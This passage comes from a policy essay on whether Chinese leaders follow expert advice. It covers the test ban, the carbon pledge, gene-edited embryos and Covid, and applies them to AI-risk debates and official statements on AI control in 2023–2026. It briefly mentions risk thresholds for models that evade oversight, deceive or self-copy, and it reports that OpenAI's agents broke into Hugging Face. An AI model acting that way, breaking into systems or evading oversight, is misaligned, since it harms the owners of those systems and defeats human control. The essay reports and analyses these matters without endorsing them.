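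The weapons scientists, who knew most about the weapons and held high office, influenced the timetable but lost on the main question. Wang reports that after the United States proposed a complete ban in 1992, Zhu and others persuaded the government to speed up its testing while it still could. China carried out six tests in the 25 months to July 1996, twice its historical average, then announced a moratorium hours after the last one and signed the treaty that September. Zou Yunhua, a military officer who had been Zhu's assistant and attended the 1988 talks, had written in 1994 that a ban was inevitable. She was right, but she could have predicted this by watching other governments.

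Richard Garwin, an American physicist who took part in the exchanges for decades, counts China's signature among their achievements. Panofsky claimed only that the exchanges had probably helped persuade China to stop insisting on a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions. He Zuoxiu, one of the Chinese physicists in the talks, did change his mind about such explosions, but he said that radioactive pollution, not Panofsky, had convinced him. The chronology in Gill and Medeiros, however, suggests that China's demand for peaceful explosions probably served to slow the negotiations while its scientists finished testing. China gave up its main objections soon after announcing in June 1996 that it needed only one more test.

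Foreign pressure also helps explain the decision. Japan suspended grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995, and China's Central Asian neighbours protested. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Wang thinks the exchanges mattered, but concedes that their effect on policy is hard to measure because the archives are closed.

### Learning or adaptation

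Scholars have debated whether changes like this one show learning or adaptation, terms that the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston used in the title of a 1996 article. Leaders learn when their beliefs or goals change, for example if they come to think that a test ban makes every country safer, including their own. They adapt when they want the same things as before but new circumstances call for different behaviour. The distinction matters because leaders who have only adapted may change course again when the pressure eases.

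In his later book *Social States* (2008), Johnston looks at what happened to Chinese diplomats inside international institutions. He distinguishes three processes. In mimicking, newcomers copy what others in the group do. In social influence, they cooperate to gain approval or avoid disgrace. They change their minds only in persuasion. He concludes that growing contact with other countries' officials led China to accept commitments that constrained it more. But Rosemary Foot points out in a review that, under the theory, people can behave as the group expects without changing their beliefs.

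Social influence best fits China's decision on the test ban. The foreign ministry won the argument by appealing to China's image, and Gill and Medeiros found that the leaders justified the decision in terms of national interest and showed little sign of a new belief in shared security. Some individuals may have learned more than their government did. Zhu, who had spent his career making nuclear weapons, told the Americans in 1991 that people had exaggerated their military significance. But this view was close to China's official policy of never using nuclear weapons first, so it is uncertain how much his thinking had changed.

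China's actions since then also look more like adaptation. As of May 2026, it had still not ratified the treaty (*How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). The United States hasn't ratified it either. In early 2026, Washington accused China of having carried out a nuclear test in 2020 (*US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control*, The Loop). *Keeping Pace with the Times* (Wu, 2025) describes a Chinese tradition of arms control that values secrecy and puts military strength ahead of reassuring rivals, and three decades of scientific exchanges have not displaced it.

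### The carbon pledge

On 22 September 2020, Xi told the United Nations that China aimed to become carbon neutral before 2060. The pledge surprised most of China's climate specialists. According to Bloomberg News' *The secret origins of China's 40-year plan to end carbon emissions* (2020), a retired climate negotiator asked online whether the goal was achievable. But researchers at Tsinghua had quietly spent more than a year modelling ways to reach net zero. Xie Zhenhua, China's former special envoy on climate change, oversaw the work, and He Jiankun, a former vice president of the university, led it. Carbon Brief's *Influential academics reveal how China can achieve its 'carbon neutrality' goal* adds that 18 other Chinese institutes took part.

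This is the strongest of the four cases for expert influence, because the work came before the decision, the man in charge had access to the leaders, and the policy matched the advice. Xie was modest about this influence, saying in a passage of the Bloomberg report reprinted by Energy Bulletin that his institute had sent proposals to leaders and departments, and that "it seems our proposals had some impact".

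The modelling may have persuaded Xi to make the pledge, or it may only have shown him that a pledge he already wanted was feasible. He had diplomatic reasons to want one, since European leaders, including Angela Merkel and Ursula von der Leyen, had pressed him on climate days before. *Shaping China's Climate Community* (2023), a study of three leading figures, including He and Xie, finds that over three decades the influence of China's climate experts depended on the leadership's active support.

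The experts' public statements would not have helped an outsider predict the pledge. Tsinghua presented its results in October, after Xi had announced it. At the launch, a vice minister of ecology and environment said the findings would support low-carbon development, according to Energy Foundation China (2020). The advice that mattered had been given privately, and most of the specialists who could have spoken publicly did not know about it.

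The pledge will be expensive. Dialogue Earth's *Researchers unveil roadmap for a carbon neutral China by 2060* describes the Tsinghua roadmap, under which China, whose economy still ran mainly on coal, would reach net zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. But the pledge's deadline, 40 years away, leaves most of the cost to later governments.

### Edited embryos

On 26 November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of human embryos to protect them from HIV, and that twin girls had been born. Within a day, more than a hundred Chinese biomedical researchers condemned him in a joint statement that called the experiment "crazy". Quartz's *More than 100 Chinese scientists have condemned the CRISPR baby experiment* lists 122 signatories, most of them at Chinese universities, hospitals and research institutes, though at least one worked at Stanford. BioCentury's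 *Chinese researchers rebuke scientist for CRISPR babies* (2018) counts 124 and reports that they also asked the authorities to investigate and to enact strict rules quickly.

The signatories did not speak for the state, but the state agreed with them almost at once. The National Health Commission demanded a thorough investigation, and by 27 November officials and scientists were denouncing the experiment together, Shepherd and Ruwitch (2018) reported for Reuters in *Scientists, officials in China abhor gene editing that geneticist claims*. The next day the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, a state institution, issued a statement. The commission's website later carried the academy's account of its response, which Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2018) gave in *Gene-edited babies*.

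In December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. A year later the legislature amended the Criminal Law to make implanting a gene-edited embryo an offence in serious cases. The scientists had waited 25 months for the legislature to pass the kind of strict rule they had asked for. The amendment took effect in March 2021.

Here the experts' public view predicted policy very well. But their statement probably did little to cause that policy, because the health ministry had already banned gene editing of embryos for reproduction in 2003. The ban lacked serious penalties, and a scandal that embarrassed the country gave the legislature ample reason to add them. The new offence cost the economy almost nothing and helped repair what the scientists had called a "huge blow" to the reputation of Chinese research.

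### Living with Covid

Zhang Wenhong was one of China's best-known doctors during the pandemic. He directed the infectious diseases department at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai and spoke at the city's official briefings. On 29 July 2021, during an outbreak of the Delta variant, he wrote on the social network Weibo that Covid would keep spreading even if everyone got vaccinated, though it would spread more slowly and kill fewer people. He said every country would have to find a way to coexist with the virus, but China's policy at the time was to eliminate every outbreak.

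Other prominent scientists, including the respiratory specialist Zhong Nanshan, had already said that the virus would be around for a long time, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's Dr Fauci talks about coexisting with virus, cue social media storm*. Zhang Wenhong's post drew a much fiercer reaction because people read it as criticism of the policy. On 7 August Gao Qiang, a former health minister, attacked the idea of coexistence in an article on an account run by the *People's Daily*. He said he was surprised that some Chinese experts, whom he did not name, supported the idea. According to China Digital Times, he called its supporters "capitulationists".

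Others went further, calling Zhang Wenhong a traitor online and accusing him of plagiarising his doctoral thesis. Fudan University investigated and soon reported faulty citations but no proven fraud, according to Caixin Global's *University Clears Zhang Wenhong of Academic Fraud Accusations* (2021). Terra Daily's *China's Fauci probed for plagiarism after questioning Covid policy* reports that police in Jiangxi province detained a teacher for 15 days for commenting online that the country could coexist with the virus.

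Gao held no office by then, so his article was not an official position either, though many readers took it for one. He was the better guide to policy in 2021 because he defended what the government was already doing. *Coexist with COVID-19 narratives in China*, a scholarly briefing from September 2021, judged that the leadership did not agree with Zhang Wenhong. The leadership had also tied its prestige to the policy. The American broadcaster KION reported that the Party presented its success against the virus as proof that its political system was superior.

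The authorities let Zhang Wenhong remain in public life. The *Global Times* said people had misinterpreted his remarks, which allowed him to keep his reputation without the policy changing. In November 2021 he was again answering questions at a Shanghai government briefing, according to Fudan University's *Virus fighter Zhang Wenhong honored as outstanding educator* (2021). His appearance there did not mean that Beijing shared his view on coexisting with the virus, and the policy did not change for another year.

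The government abandoned most of its controls on 7 December 2022, a little over 16 months after his post. He had been right that China would have to live with the virus, but nothing suggests that his advice caused the change. The Omicron variant spread too fast for the controls to contain, lockdowns were damaging the economy, and protests had broken out in several cities in late November.

### When advice mattered

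The table separates the weapons scientists' two requests, because the leaders treated them differently.

| Advice | Had leaders fixed a line? | Did it serve their other goals? | Cost to growth | Shock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test faster before a ban (1992) | Not on the pace of testing | Yes: a stronger arsenal | Small | The American proposal for a ban | Adopted |
| Delay signing and keep testing (1994–96) | Probably, in favour of signing | Partly, but it hurt China's image | Some: Japan had suspended grants | China became the only country testing | Rejected |
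| Aim for net zero (2019–20) | Not on a date | Yes: diplomatic standing | High, but spread over 40 years | None obvious | Adopted |
| Punish embryo editing (2018) | Yes, on the experts' side | Yes: the reputation of Chinese science | Very small | The birth of the twins | Law passed after 25 months |
| Live with Covid (2021) | Yes, against the expert | No: it undercut a political success | Disputed at the time | Omicron and protests, a year later | Rebuked; policy changed after 16 months |

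The experts' success seems to have depended most on whether the leaders had already settled on a position. Neither Zhu's rank nor Zhang Wenhong's fame was enough to overturn one, whereas the Tsinghua modellers worked on a question that was still open. Cost mattered less than one might expect. Xi adopted the carbon pledge, the most expensive of these policies, perhaps because it would bring diplomatic credit long before most of the expense fell due. The two shocks inside China, the birth of the twins and the spread of Omicron, were followed by changes that the experts had wanted, but the shocks might have led to the same changes without the experts' advice.

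These cases can't show how often Chinese leaders take expert advice. They were chosen because they are well documented and had clear outcomes, and advice that a ministry quietly ignored seldom leaves a record. There are also too few cases to separate the effects of the different conditions. In embryo editing, all the conditions favoured the experts, so any one of them might have been enough.

Whether AI scientists meet the conditions depends on what they ask for. China's leaders have settled on developing AI quickly, but they have not taken a position against talk of losing control. Xi has used the phrase himself, and no former minister has attacked Andrew Yao in the *People's Daily* as Gao attacked Zhang Wenhong. A scientist who asks for better safety tests is in roughly the same position as the Tsinghua modellers, because the proposal leaves the main policy alone and could improve China's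 standing abroad. Asking for a ban on superintelligence puts a scientist closer to Zhang Wenhong's position.

The pledge to reach carbon neutrality by 2060 also let China keep burning coal in 2021, whereas a pause in AI development would slow Chinese companies immediately. Spending a third of research budgets on safety would take money from other work starting in the first year.

The best-known AI shocks so far have happened abroad. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Chinese regulators could treat the episode as a warning without having to answer for it, whereas He Jiankui's experiment embarrassed China itself. A serious accident with a Chinese model would be a closer parallel to that experiment, and it might make the leaders more receptive to advice they have already received.

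By 1996 every other nuclear power had stopped testing, so China would have been isolated if it had refused to sign the test ban. Scientists who hope for a similar agreement on AI also lack that diplomatic pressure. No leading AI power has stopped developing more capable systems, so China would not be isolated if it continued.

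## What Chinese officials say when they speak for themselves

Chinese officials have talked publicly about the dangers of AI since 2023, at the United Nations, in talks with the United States and at the foreign ministry's daily briefings. These remarks state official positions directly, so nobody has to infer them from what a scientist was allowed to sign. But officials usually want something from their audience, and most of these remarks were addressed to foreigners.

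### The first statements, in 2023

At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that people must keep the ability to stop AI at critical moments and that the world had to prevent risks that went beyond human control. He did not say who should be able to stop an AI system or what would count as a critical moment. He also complained that some developed countries were seeking technological hegemony. Zeng Yi spoke at the same meeting as an invited scientist and did not represent the government. He also wanted people to stay in control, but he warned of human extinction, which Zhang did not mention.

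China went further on paper that November by signing the Bletchley Declaration, which made it the government's stated position that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm. The declaration also named a cause close to the scientists' main worry, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". But the British hosts had organised the drafting, and the text called for little more than research and further meetings. Wu Zhaohui, the vice science minister who represented China, said in his speech that all countries, whatever their size, had an equal right to develop and use AI.

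A more specific text followed at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories agreed to work out thresholds for severe risks, including models that evade human oversight, deceive people or copy themselves without permission. China took part in the ministerial session but did not sign. It gave no detailed public reason, and it may have objected more to joining a group made up largely of American allies than to the wording. Still, it had accepted a general warning and then stayed out of a text that resembled the red lines Chinese scientists had signed in Beijing two months earlier.

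### Geneva, May 2024

A week before the Seoul summit, the Chinese and American governments held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva. President Biden and Xi had agreed the previous November that their experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI systems. The American readout, Watson (2024), *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*, lists six Chinese bodies at the table:

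- the foreign ministry
- the science ministry
- the state planning agency
- the internet regulator
- the industry ministry
- the office of the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which coordinates foreign policy for the leadership

This was a serious delegation because it included most of the agencies that shape China's AI rules, and the commission's office represented the Party itself. Neither country's defence ministry is on the list.

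The American delegates said AI had to be safe, secure and trustworthy for countries to benefit from it. They also raised concerns about its misuse, "including by the PRC". The Chinese side said in its readout that AI should serve people and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing it. China also objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. Both sides accepted that AI brought risks as well as opportunities.

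Neither readout mentions catastrophe, extinction or loss of control. The delegates may have discussed these subjects, since each readout summarizes a day of talks in a few paragraphs. But each government chose what to publish, and each included complaints about the other. Anyone who took the scientists' statements as a preview of China's negotiating position would have expected red lines in Geneva, but the Chinese government published none.

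### Pandora's box

Chinese officials gave more vivid warnings in 2025. In January, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's seven top leaders, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that nobody should accelerate on a motorway without being sure of the brakes. Xie Feng, China's ambassador to Washington, later said that AI could open a "Pandora's box". He argued that the United States and China should therefore cooperate, and that the world did not need technological blockades.

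Xie's argument shows why a diplomat's warning is hard to interpret. China wanted Washington to lift its controls on advanced chips. If AI is a shared danger, the two countries have a reason to work together, and the chip controls look like an obstacle. So an ambassador had good reason to talk about Pandora's box whether or not anyone in Beijing was frightened. Ding's rank makes his remark somewhat stronger evidence, but he was also speaking to foreign business leaders, who wanted to hear that China was a responsible power.

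### The three summits of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

| Meeting | AI in the Chinese account | AI in the American account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Nothing explicit in the readout | Nothing explicit in the readout |
| Washington, September | Keep AI under human control; prevent "misuse and abuse"; hold a dialogue; set up a channel for incidents | A dialogue and an incident channel, both under the name "Super Intelligence" |
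| Shenzhen, November | Guard against "safety risks"; keep AI under human control | "Joint guardrails"; people to stay involved in military decisions |

AI was widely expected to feature in Beijing, but the leaders discussed it only lightly, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Chinese scholars described the meeting more enthusiastically than the readout did. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) said the meeting had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue between the two countries. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought the promise of the new consultation channels was uncertain.

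According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's official readout, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi told Trump in Washington that the two countries could compete in AI but had more to gain from cooperation, and should not "guard against each other". He wanted them to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and work together to prevent its misuse and abuse. "AI must be kept under human control," he added. Xinhua reported in *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) that he had made the same point earlier that day at the arrival ceremony on the White House lawn. In the Chinese version of the conversation, carried in Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), Trump replied that AI bears on the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking.

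In Washington, the only dangers Xi named were misuse and abuse, both of which are human acts. He did not say what would happen if people lost control of AI. In July he had spoken of preventing loss of control, so his Washington remarks were a milder version of his own position.

Two days later, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced the practical results, which were a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. By agreeing to the channel, Beijing accepted the kind of alerts that U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed earlier that month. The channel also resembles the joint safety protocols that Xue had asked for in April, but Beijing agreed to it only after Bessent's proposal.

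The dialogue's American name could easily mislead people. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump had decided to call AI "super intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake, so the name has little to do with the superintelligence that Yao and Zeng wanted to prohibit. China's foreign ministry said it attached importance to the new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), but the Chinese announcement called the subject AI. China has not agreed to talks about whether anyone should build a machine that outperforms all humans.

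In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked China and the United States to strengthen coordination "to guard against safety risks" from AI and to make sure it always stays under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) covers this request in one sentence, after the passage on drugs, illegal migration and telephone fraud, and mentions neither the incident channel nor the round of dialogue due that month. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders had only about an hour and that new American restrictions on AI chips had soured the mood beforehand.

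The Americans described a more substantial result. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. Xi had accepted a narrower version of Bessent's point in 2024, when he and Biden agreed to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The Chinese account neither includes nor contradicts the American claims, but a foreign leader's description of what Xi agreed to is weaker evidence of China's position than China's own text.

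Xi has now repeated the phrase about human control to an American president twice in two months, and his government has agreed to a channel for emergencies. The agreement is some evidence that Chinese leaders take AI accidents seriously, but they could want such a channel without fearing human extinction. It would be just as useful if an AI agent launched a cyberattack and one country mistook it for an attack by the other.

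### Who said what in September

The best test of the official view came twelve days before the Washington summit. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that the industry must slow development of its most advanced models. He wrote that America's ability to slow down would depend on its lead over authoritarian governments, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. To protect that lead, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on "distillation", in which a company trains its model on a rival model's output. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for a slowdown that weekend.

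Within days, headlines reported that Beijing had rejected the idea. The remarks behind them came from several bodies with very different authority.

| Who | Date | What they said | What they were talking about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun | 14 September | "Fear-mongering" harms global AI governance | American claims that China's AI is a threat |
| *Global Times* | 14 September | The essay is a "Cold War script" | Amodei's proposals against China |
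| *China Daily* | 14 September | American AI companies and the US national security community smear China for their own ends | American attitudes to competition |
| Commerce ministry, in one report | 14 September | The essay proves that America seeks "technological hegemony" | American aims |
| Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun | 15 September | Strengthen safeguards so AI does not get "out of control" | AI's risks |

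The phrase "Cold War script" came from a newspaper, but the headline of Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, attributes it to "Beijing". Stan also attributes the remark about hegemony to the commerce ministry, citing the *Global Times*. Sheehan and Zhuang's (2026) Carnegie Endowment study, *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, describes the official response in detail but mentions only the foreign ministry and state media. The commerce ministry may have commented too, but the attribution needs better support before anyone treats the remark as a second ministry's position.

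In Chinese, Guo spoke of "spreading all kinds of threat narratives" (*sanbo gezhong weixie xushi*, 散播各种威胁叙事), together with confrontation and vicious competition. The foreign ministry's own English transcript uses the word "fear-mongering", which sounds like a dismissal of people who fear AI, and *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* understood it that way. According to Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, a reporter had asked Guo about calls for AI companies to slow down and about the claim that China's advantage in AI could endanger American national security. Chinese officials constantly complain about foreigners who portray China as a threat, and the question invited that complaint.

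Guo's answer didn't mention slowing down. He said that AI concerned the well-being of all humanity and that everyone should promote its open and inclusive development, then criticised the threat narratives. Journalists from the state broadcaster CCTV evidently thought he was defending China. Their report, *外交部：散播威胁叙事只会干扰AI全球治理进程* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), summarised the question as one about American companies calling Chinese AI a threat and left out the slowdown.

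The next day a reporter asked Guo more directly about the slowdown proposals and how China assessed AI's risks. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI's rapid development made it all the more important to regulate the technology well and "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He said China took AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, and cited the regulator's safety framework, published the day before, as part of its response. He also said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone.

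This second answer received much less attention abroad, but it is the better guide to the official position on AI risk because the question was about risk. Several of its phrases come from Xi's Shanghai speech in July, so Guo was repeating the approved line and added little to what Xi had already said. The answer does show that the line did not change during a public quarrel with the Americans, when a spokesperson could have found it convenient to call the whole danger an American invention.

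### Did the state reject the scientists' view?

The scientists have claimed that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and that governments should therefore restrain its development. The official response to the first claim has been fairly sympathetic. Even the *Global Times*, on the day it attacked Amodei, ran another article that accepted that the risks were real. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) wrote that crowning a winner in the AI race would clearly not make the shared risks disappear, and criticised American policymakers for weighing safety against the wish to stay ahead of China.

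In mid-November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival, according to jacquesthibs. This resembles what Yao and Xue wrote with Bengio in 2023. Sheehan called the *Qiushi* warning the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The Chinese term, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, so the journal may not have meant runaway self-improvement. Some readers took the article for the journal's own opinion and saw no change of policy in it. But *Qiushi* exists to explain the Party's thinking, and its editors probably wouldn't have printed the warning if they thought the leadership found it ridiculous.

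The second claim has had much less success. The *Qiushi* article did not call for AI to slow down. Guo had the chance to support a slowdown on 15 September and avoided the question. Xi then met Trump twice and could have proposed a slowdown without any of Amodei's conditions about chips, but neither Chinese account records such a proposal. Lee reports that Trump wrote, before the September talks, that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. The Chinese readout does not confirm this, and Trump is an odd source for China's view, but Chinese conduct has given him little reason to change his mind.

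Chinese officials' response to Amodei shows that their position differs from that of Xue and Zeng, who had both backed the superintelligence statement. That statement called for a ban, while Amodei wanted only to slow down the race. If the Chinese state had agreed with Xue and Zeng, it could have replied that Amodei did not go far enough, which would have embarrassed the Americans with no immediate downside for China. Officials instead talked about safeguards, the United Nations and respect for China.

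The state has accepted a general version of the scientists' warning and ignored their most demanding remedy, so saying that it rejected their view goes too far. No official is known to have said that a slowdown would be wrong in principle, which leaves Beijing free to support one later.

### Did it reject only the messenger?

Sheehan and Zhuang argue that the official anger was overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talked about China. They write that when someone combines a policy proposal with an attack on the Communist Party in one essay, the Party will always respond to the attack. The timing supports them. In June and July, Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said that safety might require a deliberate slowdown. The Chinese press gave their statements some coverage, but officials did not reply. Officials replied only after the publication of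 an essay that named the Party as an adversary and called for tighter controls on chips.

In February 2026 *China Daily* published an interview with Zeng under a headline that included the words "Better slow than sorry". In the interview, *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng told a commentator from the *People's Daily* that superintelligence might be hard to control and might turn out to be malevolent, and argued that safety should come first. A Chinese scientist could evidently argue for caution in a state newspaper, yet seven months later *China Daily* attacked Amodei, an American executive who had also done so, in an editorial. The cases differ in that the newspaper printed a disclaimer with Zeng's interview, saying it did not necessarily share his views, and Zeng had not asked anyone to deprive China of chips.

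The anger is very weak evidence of whether the Chinese government dreads superintelligence or thinks it is nonsense. Either way, it would have objected to losing access to those advanced chips and disliked a plan under which America held China back first and negotiated afterwards.

The objections also appear to have been about more than who was calling for a slowdown. On 16 September Qi quoted Guo's "fear-mongering" remark in the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, and described it as a response to the "slow down" narrative. One expert in the article, Li Yong, treated the danger itself as a pretext, saying that technology companies cited runaway AI as a "face-saving excuse" for huge investments that had not yet given them a decisive lead. Another, Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wanted the others to stop while it kept going. His objection would apply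 to any slowdown, whoever proposed it.

Outside the state media, Sheehan and Zhuang found more doubt than hostility. Much of the coverage in Chinese business and technology publications was factual and described where different American executives stood. Many sceptics questioned Amodei's motives, while others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. According to Stan, Xiao Qian of Xue's institute at Tsinghua pointed out to the *Global Times* that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. This is a fair point about Anthropic's interests, but it doesn't settle whether a slowdown would be a good idea.

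In private conversations, some influential members of China's AI policy community told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried about the risks of the most advanced AI and were interested in pacing as a possible response. Sheehan and Zhuang don't claim that this view is common, and they write that the wider community is "in no way embracing pacing". Outsiders also can't tell how close these people are to decision-making. The people most willing to discuss a slowdown with American researchers are probably more sympathetic to it than their colleagues. But they had little to gain publicly from expressing interest in private, and doing so carried some risk because state newspapers had just attacked the idea. Their interest is therefore some evidence that the subject is still open.

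Sheehan and Zhuang are therefore right that the anger was mainly about China's treatment, and that many people who doubted the plan had not ruled it out. But Beijing would not necessarily have welcomed the same proposal from someone more polite. If China's leaders had secretly wanted a slowdown, they would probably have hinted at it between September and December, for example by asking for it at the new dialogue and saying that they had. They might have told Guo to reject the idea when he was asked if they had already ruled it out. They did neither, which is consistent with a government that is worried about the technology, wants to catch up with America, and sees no need to choose while the Americans aren't slowing down either.

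### Gao speaks, and three others do not

Chinese scientists discussed the subject again on 2 December at an AI governance forum that Tsinghua co-hosted in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, told the audience that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another". He wanted regulation to focus on making systems trustworthy. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal 2026), which relays a *South China Morning Post* report, describes Gao as a member of a national strategic advisory committee on AI.

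Gao's seat on an advisory committee gives him no more authority to speak for the state than Xue's does, so his view can't be taken as Beijing's answer to Amodei. It is closer than Yao's to what the government does, since China is developing AI as fast as it can. It is also what one would expect from him, because he has long thought that AGI is far away.

Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin are not known to have responded publicly to Amodei's essay. Their silence doesn't show whether they agreed with the foreign ministry or with Amodei. They may have thought it unwise to support an American who had just called for sanctions on their country's AI industry, or nobody may have asked them. Yao and Zhang had already signed a statement in London that April asking governments for binding thresholds that would delay the release of dangerous models. They could want those delays and still object to a plan that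 starts by cutting off Chinese laboratories' chips.
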